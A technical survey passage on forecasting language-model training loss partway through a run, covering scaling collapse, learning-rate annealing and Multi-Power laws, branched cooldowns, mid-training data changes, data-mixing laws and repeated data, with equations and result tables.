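Bergsma and colleagues built Celerity, a family of models in five sizes from 300 million to 3.9 billion parameters, which they trained at 20, 80 and 234 tokens per parameter. A model trained at 234 is 62% smaller than the compute-optimal model with the same loss, but takes an estimated 67% more compute to train. The loss curves of the different sizes matched closely at 80 tokens per parameter. At 20 they differed slightly early on, probably because warmup took up different shares of the runs. At 234, the larger models' training loss fell further than expected late in the run, but their loss on held-out text followed the expected curve, so held-out loss is safer to forecast.

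When the 1.8-billion-parameter run at 234 tokens per parameter went wrong, its smoothed loss visibly rose only after 90% of training. Bergsma and colleagues compared its loss curve with the reference curve from the 500-million-parameter model and found that the two had begun to separate at about 60%. The final loss of an unfinished run is unknown, so for such comparisons they estimate it by choosing the value that best aligns the curves between 25% and 50% of training.

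The earlier date led the team to notice that the trouble had started when the job restarted on a different set of computers, rather than look for repeated data late in the run. The cause was a numerical error in the loss code that occurred only when the hardware processed data in chunks of certain sizes. After the team fixed the error and restarted from a point before the curves separated, the run followed the reference closely. A forecast made at 50% would have missed the error because it had not yet occurred.

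This kind of check can miss a fault that affects both the small and large runs. *Plumbline* (2026), a paper on validating training code, makes this point about comparisons between runs that share new model code. The Celerity error showed up because it did not affect the reference run.

### Stopping poor settings early

Bergsma and colleagues also tested whether predicted final losses could show early on which runs to drop in a search for the best training settings. Instead of training a small reference model for every combination of $\tau$ and tokens per parameter, they fitted a formula for the curve's shape to their 111-million-parameter runs:

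$$\hat{\ell}(x) = \left(\frac{1+\epsilon_1}{x+\epsilon_1}\right)^{m} + b\,\bigl(\eta(x)+\epsilon_2\bigr)^{q}$$

The first term is a power law in training progress, and the second adds the effect of the learning rate $\eta(x)$, measured relative to its peak. They fixed $m$ at 0.05, made $b$ a power law in $\tau$ and $q$ a power law in tokens per parameter, and used small constants $\epsilon_1$ and $\epsilon_2$ to avoid extreme values at the two ends. They then divided the result by its value at $x = 1$. The table gives the average error of the predicted shape over the last 80% of training:

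| Model size | Curves | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| 111M (used for the fit) | 112 | 1.37% |
| 266M | 40 | 0.75% |
| 610M | 102 | 1.07% |
| 1.7B | 21 | 0.66% |
| 3.3B | 7 | 0.54% |

At a loss of 2, an error of 0.54% is about 0.01 nats. Bergsma and colleagues attribute the improvement at larger sizes partly to having tried fewer extreme settings at those sizes, so it may not continue.

In a search for the best weight decay, this method picked a setting whose final loss was almost as low as the best one's. It could do so after 30% of training for a 1.7-billion-parameter model and after 10% for a 3.3-billion-parameter one. Choosing the run with the lowest loss so far failed for the smaller model. But in a batch-size search at that size, the method's predictions beat that rule only from 40% of training onwards.

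Ranking settings is easier than predicting the final loss, because an error common to all the runs does not change their order. In three of four searches, the method predicted the final loss with a much smaller average error than assuming the loss would stay at its current value. In the fourth, one run with a very large batch was so noisy for the first 60% of training that the method could not align its curve with the predicted shape.

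### Larger models and image generators

*K2-Horizon* (K2 Team, 2026), from Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, reports the published comparison with the largest models. The team trained models of 3.7, 7 and 32 billion parameters on the same 22 trillion tokens, along with a 36-billion-parameter model that uses only about 5 billion for each token. The four rescaled curves nearly coincide, even though tokens per parameter differ by a factor of more than eight, a difference the team adjusted $\tau$ to compensate for.

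This is weaker support for forecasting than it looks. In Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, the data penalty does not depend on model size, so models trained on the same data see their loss fall by the same number of nats over the rest of the run. With the corrected constants, after 30% of training the 3.7-billion-parameter model would be 0.74% above its final loss and the 32-billion-parameter model 0.78%, so their curves would nearly coincide anyway. The team also rescaled the curves using final losses it already knew, and did not report a forecast. It left out its 375-billion-parameter flagship model, whose data mix changed partway through training.

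*ABRA* (Chickering, Lin and colleagues, 2026) also found scaling collapse outside language, in diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise. It compared the loss curves of models with 60 million to 2 billion parameters, trained at a constant learning rate, up to 200 image tokens per parameter, its estimate of the compute-optimal ratio. After the first 15% of training, the curves differed no more between sizes than between seeds, but Chickering and colleagues could check this only for the three sizes up to 250 million parameters, which they had trained with four seeds each. Diffusion losses are also extremely noisy, so agreement within the noise is an easier test to pass than it was for Qiu and colleagues.

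### When a reference curve is available

The method needs a family of models built with one recipe. A company that changes its architecture or optimizer for a new flagship has to train small versions with the same changes. These need little compute, because at fixed tokens per parameter, a model a tenth of the size needs about a hundredth as much. Other conditions are harder for large companies to meet. Bergsma and colleagues tested only AdamW and a single pass through the data, and they warn that large changes to the data during training may alter the pattern. Loss spikes can also push a curve away from the reference curve, sometimes for a long time.

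A good match still lets you predict only a model's final loss, not its benchmark scores. At 234 tokens per parameter, the five Celerity models scored 53%, 61%, 48%, 65% and 67%, in order of size, on BoolQ, a set of yes/no reading questions. The 900-million-parameter model did worse than one a third as large, and nobody could have predicted that from the shape of its loss curve.

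## How the learning-rate schedule distorts intermediate loss

Loss falls quickly when the learning rate comes down, so a checkpoint saved at a high learning rate has a higher loss than the same model would reach if the developer lowered the learning rate from that point and ended the run. A developer who has only the big run's own loss curve must correct for this effect. A smaller model's curve already includes it, because the small run went through the same schedule.

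### Why loss falls with the learning rate

Each update is computed from a small sample of the data, so it moves the weights partly in a useful direction and partly at random. *Scaling Law with Learning Rate Annealing* (Tissue, Wang and Wang, 2024) compares training to going down a slide while swinging from side to side against its walls. Progress down the slide is slow but lasting, and the height of the swings depends on the current learning rate. When the rate is lowered, the swings shrink and the loss drops within a few thousand steps. A lower rate also slows the descent, so developers don't start with one.

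*Straight to Zero* (2025), an earlier paper from Bergsma's team, gives a related explanation based on AdamW's averaging of past updates. The schedule determines how much each update counts in that average. Lowering the learning rate linearly to zero balances old and new updates well, while lowering it abruptly gives the last updates too little weight. Neither explanation is a complete theory. *Training Dynamics of the Cooldown Stage in Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rate Scheduler* describes the mechanisms behind the drop in loss as still poorly understood, and finds that the shape of the cooldown substantially affects the result.

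### Constant, cosine and warmup-stable-decay schedules

After warmup, a constant schedule stays at the peak learning rate. A cosine schedule starts falling at once and follows

$$\eta_t = \frac{1+a}{2}\,\eta_{\max} + \frac{1-a}{2}\,\eta_{\max}\cos\!\left(\frac{\pi t}{T}\right)$$

where $\eta_t$ is the learning rate at step $t$, $\eta_{\max}$ is the peak, $T$ is the planned number of steps and $a$ is the final rate as a fraction of the peak, usually 0.1. A warmup-stable-decay (WSD) schedule stays at the peak for most of the run and lowers the rate only in a cooldown at the end, typically over the last 10% to 20% of steps. DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, two large Chinese models, used schedules of this kind.

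The cosine formula includes the planned training length $T$, so $T$ affects the learning rate at every step. A checkpoint from a third of the way through a long cosine run is therefore different from the final model of a run a third as long. Hägele, Bakouch and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws and Compute-Optimal Training*, argue that this has made scaling research needlessly complex, since each training length needs its own run. They found that a constant rate followed by a cooldown scales as predictably as cosine, and the constant part can be reused for any number of training lengths.

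Early loss in a warmup-stable-decay (WSD) run follows a clean power law, but that part of the curve doesn't include the final drop caused by learning-rate decay. In a cosine run, intermediate loss already includes some of that drop, and a plain power law can't separate it from ordinary progress.

### The annealing law

Tissue and colleagues add one term to the power law to account for annealing, which is another word for lowering the learning rate:

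$$L(s) = L_0 + A\,S_1^{-\alpha} - C\,S_2$$

- $L(s)$ is the loss at step $s$.
- $S_1$ is the sum of the learning rates at all steps so far, the area under the schedule. It replaces the number of tokens as the measure of progress.
- $S_2$ is the annealing area, which grows when the learning rate falls and shrinks when it rises.
- $L_0$, $A$, $\alpha$ and $C$ are positive constants that come out of the fit.

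They made $S_2$ depend on past changes because the loss reacts late. When they lowered the learning rate and then raised it again, the loss kept falling for a while after the rate had turned. They therefore keep a running total $m_i$ of recent reductions, which fades by a factor $\lambda$ at every step:

$$m_i = \lambda\,m_{i-1} + (\eta_{i-1} - \eta_i), \qquad S_2 = \sum_{i=1}^{s} m_i$$

With $\lambda$ at 0.999, the value they used, a reduction in the rate takes effect over roughly the next thousand steps.

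They fitted the law to two 20,000-step runs of a model with 594 million parameters, one with a constant rate and one with a cosine schedule. The result was

$$L = 2.628 + 0.429\,S_1^{-0.550} - 0.411\,S_2.$$

With these constants and their peak rate of 2 × 10⁻⁴, the law gives the following losses:

| Schedule | $A S_1^{-\alpha}$ at 60,000 steps | $C S_2$ at 60,000 steps | Loss at 60,000 | Loss of a 20,000-step run |
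|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.109 | 0 | 2.737 | 2.828 |
| Cosine to zero | 0.160 | 0.082 | 2.706 | 2.840 |
| WSD, last 10% linear to zero | 0.113 | 0.069 | 2.672 | 2.787 |

Suppose a developer perfectly extrapolates the loss curve from the stable part of the 60,000-step WSD run. The forecast will be 2.737, but the run will finish at 2.672. This error of 0.065 nats is about twice the predicted gap between Chinchilla and Gopher, and better curve fitting would not reduce it. At a constant rate, $S_2$ is zero at every step, so the curve contains no information about $C$. The developer has to learn from another run how much the loss drops during the decay.

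The law also shows how much a checkpoint's loss can mislead. At step 20,000 of the constant run, the loss is 2.828. Another 2,000 steps at the same learning rate lower it to 2.818, but 2,000 steps of cooldown lower it to 2.776, which the constant run would not reach until about step 35,000.

A cosine schedule does worse than a constant rate at 20,000 steps because it slows progress too much, and Tissue and colleagues also saw this in their actual runs. The same formula gives a loss of 2.820 for a checkpoint from step 20,000 of the 60,000-step cosine run, slightly better than the finished 20,000-step cosine run. Hoffmann and colleagues had found the opposite. An intermediate checkpoint can therefore be better or worse than a shorter run that completed its schedule, depending on the settings, though the checkpoint would still improve with a cooldown.

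Tissue and colleagues used the law to predict entire loss curves for 60,000-step runs under schedules it had not been fitted to, with an average error of about 0.2%, or 0.005 nats. One of these schedules raised the rate again several times, which neither fitted run had done. The law also predicted that the best cooldown shape depends on the cooldown's length. A curve that falls steeply at first should beat a cosine-shaped one when the cooldown lasts 10% of the run, but the cosine shape should be better when it lasts half the run. Runs of 50,000 steps confirmed both predictions.

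The drop also grows with model size. To cover several sizes with one formula, Tissue and colleagues had to multiply $S_2$ by a positive power of the number of parameters. If a developer measures the drop on a small model and subtracts the same number of nats from a large model's forecast, the predicted loss will be too high.

### The Multi-Power Law

The annealing law can mispredict loss after an abrupt drop in the learning rate. If a developer cut the rate to zero, the weights would stop changing, but $S_2$ would keep growing and the predicted loss would keep falling for thousands of steps. *A Multi-Power Law for Loss Curve Prediction Across Learning Rate Schedules* (Luo, Wen and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by making the predicted benefit of a cut grow with the sum of the learning rates that follow it.

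They began with runs that had a single learning-rate cut. In one, the rate was 3 × 10⁻⁴ for 8,000 steps and 9 × 10⁻⁵ afterwards. To separate the benefit of the cut from ordinary progress, they compared this run with a constant-rate run at points where the learning rates added up to the same total. The first 3,000 steps after the cut add as much to the total as 900 steps at the old rate, so they compared step 11,000 of this run with step 8,900 of the constant-rate run. The difference in loss grew from zero and levelled off at about 0.09 nats. It approached this limit like a power law, more slowly than the exponential the annealing law implies.

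Repeating this with other rates and with several cuts in a row, they found that the eventual benefit is roughly proportional to the size of the cut and depends little on what came before. They then treated any falling schedule as a long series of tiny cuts and added up the benefits:

$$L(t) = L_0 + A\,(S_1(t) + S_W)^{-\alpha} - B\sum_{k=1}^{t}(\eta_{k-1}-\eta_k)\left[1 - \left(C\,\eta_k^{-\gamma}\,S_k(t) + 1\right)^{-\beta}\right]$$

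- $S_1(t)$ is the sum of the learning rates since the end of warmup, and $S_W$ is the sum during warmup. The first two terms give the loss of a constant-rate run with the same total.
- $\eta_{k-1}-\eta_k$ is the size of the cut at step $k$, and $B$ converts it into nats.
- $S_k(t)$ is the sum of the learning rates from step $k$ to step $t$. The square bracket is the share of the cut's benefit that has arrived by step $t$. It starts near zero and approaches 1.
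- $C$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ set how fast the benefit arrives. As long as $\gamma$ is below 1, a cut to almost zero brings almost no benefit, because there is almost no further training.

The law has seven constants, and Luo and colleagues fitted them for each model size on at most three runs: a constant and a cosine run of 24,000 steps each, and a 16,000-step run with one cut to 30% of the peak. They tested it on constant and cosine runs three times as long, on two kinds of WSD schedule and on cuts of other sizes:

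| Model size | Average error, Multi-Power Law (nats) | Average error, annealing law (nats) | Worst error, Multi-Power Law | Worst error, annealing law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25M | 0.0039 | 0.0047 | 0.40% | 0.47% |
| 100M | 0.0038 | 0.0068 | 0.58% | 0.94% |
| 400M | 0.0053 | 0.0071 | 0.70% | 1.00% |

These errors are small compared with the drop that the laws correct for, although the largest model's worst error is about 0.02 nats. Luo and colleagues trained the 25-million-parameter model with three random seeds and found a standard deviation of only 0.001 nats in the loss, so most of the remaining error comes from the formula and its fit rather than from variation between seeds.

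Fitting whole loss curves also saves compute. To predict the loss of a 400-million-parameter model after 128,000 steps of a cosine schedule, Luo and colleagues fitted an ordinary power law to the final losses of six shorter cosine runs. The Multi-Power Law, fitted to one constant and one cosine run, needed about a fifth of the compute and had less than a third of the error. Luo and colleagues then used the Multi-Power Law to search for the schedule with the lowest predicted loss. The resulting schedule resembled WSD, although the fit included no WSD runs. In training, it reached a loss more than 0.02 nats lower than cosine did.

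The constants hold only for one model, batch size and peak learning rate. Luo and colleagues refitted the law at higher peaks of 4 × 10⁻⁴ and 6 × 10⁻⁴, and it became less accurate as the peak rose. It also deviated slightly on the longest runs. The largest model they trained themselves had 1 billion parameters and used 144 billion training tokens. For a frontier run, a developer would have to either fit the cooldown constants on much smaller models and hope that the constants scale smoothly, or measure the drop in loss directly.

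### Functional scaling laws

Both formulas came from looking at curves. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Functional Scaling Laws in Kernel Regression*, derived a similar one from theory, for a simple model in which the mathematics is tractable. The model learns a target made up of many components, from easy to hard, using noisy updates. They measure progress in "intrinsic time" $t_k$, the sum of the learning rates up to step $k$. For a large enough model, the loss above the irreducible floor is, up to constant factors,

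$$e(t_k) + \sum_{j<k} K(t_k - t_j)\,\eta_j^2$$

The first term, signal learning, is the error that would remain if the updates had no noise. It falls as $t^{-s}$, where a smaller $s$ means a harder task. The second term is noise. Step $j$ adds noise in proportion to the square of its learning rate, and the "forgetting kernel" $K$ gives the fraction that remains after further training.

At a constant learning rate, new noise arrives as fast as old noise fades. According to the theory, this leaves an excess loss proportional to the learning rate divided by the batch size, which more training at that rate never removes. The floor $L_0$ that a developer fits to a constant-rate curve therefore includes this excess, and the finished model's loss can end up below it. During a cooldown, new noise almost stops while old noise continues to fade, so the loss drops quickly but not instantly.

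The theory also explains why WSD works well. A schedule that decays from the start controls the noise but spends most of its steps at low rates, so it accumulates less intrinsic time. WSD accumulates nearly as much as a constant schedule and still removes the noise at the end. In the theory, loss falls fastest with more data under WSD, second fastest under exponential decay, and slowest under a constant rate. Li and colleagues also tested the formula on real language models of 400 million and 1 billion parameters. For each size, they fitted it to a single loss curve from a schedule that cut the learning rate suddenly twice, and it closely predicted the curves for cosine and WSD schedules. Rearranged, the formula is nearly the same as the Multi-Power Law.

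*Optimal Learning Rate Schedules under Functional Scaling Laws* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) works out which schedule gives the lowest final loss. The rate should fall from the beginning for easy tasks. For hard tasks, signal learning is so slow that the rate should stay at its highest stable value for most of the run and then cool down, with the cooldown taking up a smaller share of longer runs. If this carries over to language models, the best schedule for a hard task would delay the cooldown's effect on loss until very late in the run, so a mid-run forecast could not observe it.

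These laws work best when the learning rate is adjusted for the size of the weights, which changes during training. Liu and colleagues fitted a functional scaling law to runs without Hyperball, a method that holds each weight matrix at a fixed size, and used it to predict runs with Hyperball. The error was 12.9 times larger with the plain learning rate than with the adjusted one. The adjustment also explains why a run with controlled weight size can have a higher loss than an uncontrolled run early on but a lower loss later. A developer who changes the weight decay or the optimizer between the small runs and the big one should therefore log the size of the weights.

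### Checkpoints compared with fully trained models

The distortion affects test scores as well as loss. Qi, Nie and colleagues (2025), in *EvoLM*, trained 1-billion-parameter models on 20 billion and 40 billion tokens with complete schedules. They compared these with checkpoints taken at the same token counts from a run of 160 billion tokens. The first column of scores below is the average over six multiple-choice tests of language and common sense. For the other two, they fine-tuned every model on 100,000 worked examples and gave it 16 attempts at each problem in the two easiest levels of MATH, a set of competition problems:

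| Model | Multiple-choice average | MATH level 1 | MATH level 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20B tokens, full schedule | 46.43% | 17.85% | 15.10% |
| 20B tokens, checkpoint | 46.07% | 11.44% | 12.64% |
| 40B tokens, full schedule | 49.38% | 17.96% | 14.88% |
| 40B tokens, checkpoint | 49.06% | 9.38% | 8.72% |

On the multiple-choice tests, the checkpoints scored only about 0.3 percentage points lower, a tenth of the gain from doubling the data. On MATH, they solved one-sixth to one-half fewer problems. A developer who judged the run from these checkpoints would have estimated its multiple-choice performance almost correctly but badly underestimated its math ability.

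The MATH results are noisy, though. The 40-billion-token checkpoint did worse than the 20-billion-token one on both levels, and all four models scored below 4% with a single attempt per problem. Qi and colleagues attribute the gap to the missing learning-rate decay and to data that the shorter runs repeated, but the experiment does not separate their effects.

### Branching a cooldown

The most direct remedy is to copy the checkpoint, train the copy briefly while lowering its learning rate to zero, and test the result. The main run continues from the original checkpoint at its old rate. If this cooldown makes up 10% of the shortened run, it takes one-ninth of the compute used up to the checkpoint. Branches at 25%, 50% and 75% of a planned run would add about 17% to the compute for the whole run. Training separate models would take much more. Tissue and colleagues calculate that measuring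 the final loss at 100 training lengths takes 5.05 million steps with separate cosine runs, and 11.8% of that with 10% cooldowns branched from one run at a constant learning rate.

A branch shows what the model would be like if the developer stopped training now. This is useful for safety testing, since anyone with modest compute could cool down a stolen or prematurely released checkpoint. The branch's loss is also a fair data point for the forecast. With several branches, a developer can fit the power law to the cooled-down losses instead of the raw ones and extend it to the end of the run, although a few points constrain the curve's floor poorly.

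The length of the branch affects how far the loss falls. In Tissue and colleagues' fitted law, a 2,000-step cooldown lowers the loss by 0.047 nats and a 6,000-step cooldown lowers it by 0.069. A short branch therefore gives too pessimistic a result if the main run will end with a long cooldown. A branch also can't show the effect of later faults, or of new data the developer plans to add during the real cooldown.

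A lower loss also doesn't guarantee a better model after fine-tuning. In *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Yano, Kiyono and colleagues (2026) trained models of 1 billion and 8 billion parameters with and without decay. The models trained without decay consistently did better after fine-tuning. This seems to conflict with the EvoLM result, but Yano and colleagues compared different schedules for a whole run, whereas Qi and colleagues compared short runs with pieces of a longer one. A developer who wants to forecast how the final model will perform after fine-tuning should fine-tune both the raw checkpoint and the cooled-down branch.

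Averaging the weights of several recent checkpoints can substitute for a branched cooldown and uses less compute, because it cancels some of the noise without further training. Hägele and colleagues found that averaging improves the model throughout a run. *WSM* shows that suitable weighted averages of constant-rate checkpoints can imitate cosine, linear and inverse-square-root decay. A developer could use averages for frequent checks and save branched cooldowns for important decisions.

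### Whether rankings survive the cooldown

Developers often only want to know which of several runs is best. Topollai and Choromanska (2026), in *Balancing Early Performance Sacrifices with Long-Term Gains*, tested whether a cooldown changes the ranking of runs. They trained a 100-million-parameter model at six peak learning rates, with five warmup lengths for each. At five points between 8,000 and 128,000 steps, they branched off a 5,000-step cooldown, and 128 of these branches finished.

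| Branch point (steps) | Pairs in the same order after cooldown | Peak rates with the same best warmup | Largest loss from picking too early (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 19 of 20 | 6 of 6 | 0 |
| 16,000 | 27 of 31 | 3 of 6 | 0.0047 |
| 32,000 | 50 of 56 | 4 of 6 | 0.0088 |
| 64,000 | 49 of 56 | 4 of 6 | 0.0028 |
| 128,000 | 57 of 60 | 5 of 6 | 0.0001 |

About 91% of the pairs kept their order after the cooldown, and the best warmup was the same before and after it in 22 of 30 cases. Choosing the warmup by the loss before the cooldown raised the loss afterwards by less than 0.009 nats at worst, and the average increase at each branch point was below 0.002 nats. When the best warmup did change, it was longer after the cooldown, mostly at higher peak learning rates.

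However, Topollai and Choromanska compared only runs with the same peak learning rate, whose losses fall by a similar amount during the cooldown. Runs with different peak rates are harder to compare. In the Multi-Power Law, the reduction in loss from a cooldown is proportional to the size of the learning-rate cut, so a run at twice the rate should gain up to about twice as much. A developer who compares the raw losses of two such runs before the cooldown will tend to favour the run with the lower rate, even if the other would finish with a lower loss.

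## What a mid-run change of training data does to the forecast

The methods described so far assume that the model keeps training on the same kind of text. Many developers change the data mix late in a run, often at the start of the cooldown, and a curve fitted before the change fails for two reasons.

### Why the extrapolation fails

Training loss is the model's average loss on the text it is currently training on, so it depends on how easy that text is to predict. Suppose a model has a loss of 2.6 nats on web pages and 1.0 on code. On a mix of 90% web pages and 10% code, its training loss is 2.44. If the developer changes the mix to 60% web pages and 40% code, the training loss immediately drops to 1.96, although the model is the same. New data can also raise the loss. OLMo 2, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, did much better on benchmarks than its predecessor despite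 having a higher training loss, which *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) attributes to the change in data.

A fixed held-out set keeps losses comparable when the training mix changes. The developer sets some text aside before the run and measures every checkpoint's loss on it. Separate sets for web pages, code and math work better than one, because loss can rise on one kind of text and fall on another while the average barely moves.

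The second problem is that the model learns different things after the switch, and held-out loss doesn't solve it. A curve fitted to the part of the run before the switch describes a model that continues training on the old mix. Krajewski and colleagues trained a set of models only on C4, a collection of web pages, using up to 6 × 10²¹ floating-point operations, and the models stayed at chance on code and math tasks. A forecaster could not have predicted the effect of adding math data late in training from those loss curves.

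### Mid-training in open models

Mid-training is a late phase of pretraining on a different, usually higher-quality data mix. According to *Olmo 3* (2025), Meta's Llama 3.1 models (2024) already had such a phase, after 800 billion tokens of training on long documents.

The OLMo 2 team trained its 7-billion-parameter model on 4 trillion tokens, mostly web pages, and then on 50 billion tokens of a new mix while lowering the learning rate to zero. About 47% of the new mix was strictly filtered web text, 21% was math and 17% was instructions with answers. The team ran this phase three times with the data in different orders and averaged the resulting weights. The table gives scores before and after mid-training on MMLU, on DROP, a reading test that often requires arithmetic, and on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems:

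| OLMo 2 model | MMLU | DROP | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 26.9 → 44.3 | 25.1 → 34.0 | 3.3 → 43.8 |
| 7B | 59.8 → 63.7 | 40.7 → 60.8 | 24.1 → 67.5 |
| 13B | 63.4 → 67.5 | 49.6 → 70.7 | 37.3 → 75.1 |
| 32B | 72.9 → 74.9 | 57.2 → 74.3 | 56.2 → 78.8 |

After mid-training, the 1B model solved more GSM8K problems than the 13B model had before it.

Part of this improvement comes from the lower learning rate. To separate the two effects, the team took the 7B checkpoint and ran the same 50-billion-token phase with different mixes, testing math on a sample of 200 GSM8K problems:

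| Mix for the last 50B tokens | Multiple-choice average | MMLU | GSM8K sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (the checkpoint itself) | 69.6 | 59.8 | 28.5 |
| Old mix | 74.0 | 61.8 | 27.0 |
| Better web and reference text | 75.2 | 63.1 | 28.5 |
| Better web text plus math | 75.7 | 62.3 | 52.0 |

A cooldown branched from the checkpoint on the old data would have predicted most of the multiple-choice gain and none of the math gain.

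The GSM8K gains overstate how much the models improved at math in general, because the new mix contained GSM8K's training problems and copies of them with the numbers changed. On the harder MATH problems, the 7B model's score still more than tripled, from 5.6% to 19.1%.

Olmo 3, the next generation, had a mid-training phase of 100 billion tokens with much more math, code and worked reasoning. The 7B model's average over three math benchmarks rose from 23.5 to 59.8, and the 32B model's from 48.4 to 69.7. A third phase, on long documents, then lowered these averages to 54.4 and 61.4. Late phases can also change which of two models is ahead. Apertus 8B, a Swiss open model, led Marin's 8B model in math by 19.2 to 11.2 before their final phases, but trailed it by 29.3 to 39.4 afterwards.

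The Olmo 3 team also tried two mixes of 100 billion tokens that each left out certain kinds of data. The mix without math, code and reasoning data led to a math average of 27.5 and a score of 0.1 on filling in the missing middle of a program. The mix without question-answering and instruction data led to scores of 60.8 and 37.7. A forecaster who knew everything about the checkpoint but nothing about the coming mix couldn't predict which of these results would follow.

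Even a benchmark score that has stopped moving is a poor guide to the score after the training data changes. In *How2Everything* (2026), a test of writing step-by-step instructions, OLMo 2 1B scored 1.51, 1.49 and 1.59 at three checkpoints over the last 40% of pretraining, and then 6.39 after mid-training. Published forecasts often stop before the training data changes. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (Patel, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) used early checkpoints to predict Olmo 3 7B's benchmark scores at the last checkpoint before mid-training.

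### Data-mixing laws

A data-mixing law predicts loss from the proportions of the mix. Researchers train many small models on different mixes, measure each one's loss on several kinds of text, and fit a formula. *Explaining Data Mixing Scaling Laws* (2026) compares four forms. In the table, $L_i$ is the loss on text of kind $i$, $h_j$ is the share of source $j$ in the mix, $N$ and $D$ are model size and training tokens as before, and the other letters are fitted constants:

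| Law | Predicted loss |
|---|---|
| Linear (RegMix) | $L_i = w_0 + \sum_j w_j h_j$ |
| Exponential | $L_i = c_i + k_i \exp\left(\sum_j t_{ij} h_j\right)$ |
| Additive | $L_i = E_i + \left(\sum_j C_{ij} h_j^{\gamma_{ij}}\right)^{-1} + A/N^{\alpha} + B/D^{\beta}$ |
| BiMix | $L_i = \left(B/D^{\beta} + E\right) C/h_i^{\gamma}$ |

The mixing laws differ in how the effect of a mix changes with scale. In the additive law, the mix changes only the loss floor, so two mixes differ by the same number of nats however long the model trains. In BiMix, the mix multiplies the whole loss, so the difference shrinks as the loss falls. The linear and exponential laws leave out scale, though *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining* (2026) describes how researchers combine the exponential law with ordinary scaling laws to extend it to larger models and longer runs.

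*Aioli* (2024) tested the exponential law in six data settings and found that it fit well, with an average R² (the share of the variation in loss that the formula explains) of 0.991 and a mean squared error of 8.9 × 10⁻⁴, or a typical error of about 0.03 nats. These figures come from the data used to fit the law, so its predictions for new mixes may be less accurate.

For a mid-run forecast, the bigger weakness is that these laws assume one mix from start to finish. Applied to a switch, they give the loss of a model that had trained on the new mix all along. *Aioli* also tested a step-by-step version, which starts from the current loss and subtracts an amount proportional to each source's share in the next stretch of training:

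$$L_i^{t+1} = L_i^{t} - \sum_j A_{ij}^{t}\, h_j^{t}$$

Its typical error was about 0.01 nats. This form can handle a mid-run change of training data, but the constants $A_{ij}^t$ change during training, so a forecaster would have to know their future values.

The Olmo 3 team found that data proportions that work well for a whole run may not work well for its last phase. To choose the pretraining mix, the team trained many 30-million-parameter models on 3 billion tokens each. For web pages, the chosen topic proportions lowered the loss of 1-billion-parameter models on benchmark answers by an average of 0.056 bits per byte. In mid-training, the same proportions did no better than the natural ones.

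*Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026) comes closer to a real forecast because it fits a scaling law to the first half of training steps and tests it on the second half. The law was least accurate when the data sources differed in quality, rather than in language or subject. In that case, its weighted R² on the second half was 0.71, and the predicted best share of the scarce target data was typically off by a factor of three. Mid-training usually involves this kind of change in quality.

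### Laws for continued pretraining

Continued pretraining means training an existing model further on new text. *Learning Dynamics in Continual Pre-Training for Large Language Models* (Wang, Tissue and colleagues, 2025) derives a law for the loss at every step after the switch to new data. The paper compares each run with two others that used the same learning-rate schedule, one trained only on the old data and one trained from scratch on only the new data. After the switch, the loss moves gradually from the old-data run's curve towards the new-data run's curve.

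Their formula adds one term to the annealing law of Tissue and colleagues:

$$L = L_0 + A\,(S_1^{\text{old}} + S_1^{\text{new}})^{-\alpha} - C_1 S_2^{\text{old}} - C_2 S_2^{\text{new}} + B\left[1 - (1 + k\,S_1^{\text{new}})^{-\beta}\right]$$

- $S_1^{\text{old}}$ and $S_1^{\text{new}}$ are the sums of the learning rates before and after the switch.
- $S_2^{\text{old}}$ and $S_2^{\text{new}}$ are the matching annealing areas, which capture the drop in loss from lowering the learning rate. The drop has a different size on the new data, so it needs its own constant $C_2$.
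- The last term is the distribution shift. It is zero at the switch and approaches $B$ as training continues. $B$ is positive for loss on the old kind of text, which gets worse, and negative for loss on the new kind.

The law was fitted separately to the loss on each kind of text. Its R² was 0.994 on the old data (general web pages) and 0.999 on the new data (a collection of knowledge-rich pages). A high R² is easy to reach on loss curves because most of their variation comes from the steep early part, so these values don't guarantee errors below a few hundredths of a nat.

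The shift term was nearly the same regardless of when the switch happened and across models of 106 million, 594 million and 1.7 billion parameters. If that holds for larger models, which Wang and colleagues could not test, a developer could measure the shift on a small model and add the same number of nats to the larger model's forecast.

Mixing old data into the new reduces the shift, but not in proportion to its share of the mix. In the fitted formula, the loss on the old text can rise by at most 0.27 nats if the new mix contains no old data. If old data makes up half of the new mix, the rise is only about a sixth smaller. It takes 90% old data to cut the rise by about 70%.

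In mid-training, the learning rate usually falls when the data changes. The falling learning rate lowers the loss on old text, while the data shift raises it. These effects can cancel, so the held-out loss on web pages can stay flat even when the model's capabilities change a lot. The prefix of the loss curve doesn't help to separate the effects. It contains no information about $B$, $k$, $\beta$ or $C_2$, because $S_1^{\text{new}}$ and $S_2^{\text{new}}$ are both zero before the switch.

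### Repeated data

A run also departs from its early curve when it runs out of fresh text and starts to reuse old text. Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, trained models of 14 to 600 million parameters on repeated data and extended Hoffmann and colleagues' formula:

$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{(D + \eta D')^{\beta}}, \qquad \eta = \frac{R^*}{r}\left(1 - e^{-r/R^*}\right)$$

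$D$ is the number of fresh tokens, $D'$ is the number of repeated ones, and $r = D'/D$ is the number of extra passes. The factor $\eta$ is the value of a repeated token relative to a fresh one. It starts near 1 and falls, so that endless repetition is worth only $R^*$ extra passes over fresh data. For a 600-million-parameter model with 12 billion fresh tokens, the fitted constants give $R^* = 4.0$ and these data penalties, in nats:

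| Passes over the data | Worth this many fresh passes | Penalty with repeats | Penalty if all data were fresh |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.685 | 0.685 |
| 2 | 1.9 | 0.520 | 0.507 |
| 4 | 3.1 | 0.418 | 0.375 |
| 10 | 4.6 | 0.354 | 0.252 |

Extending the single-pass law underestimates the loss by 0.013 nats after two passes and by 0.10 nats after ten. If the passes come one after another, this error can't be detected during the first pass, because the model has not yet seen any text twice. Training loss is also misleading, because the model can partly memorize repeated text.

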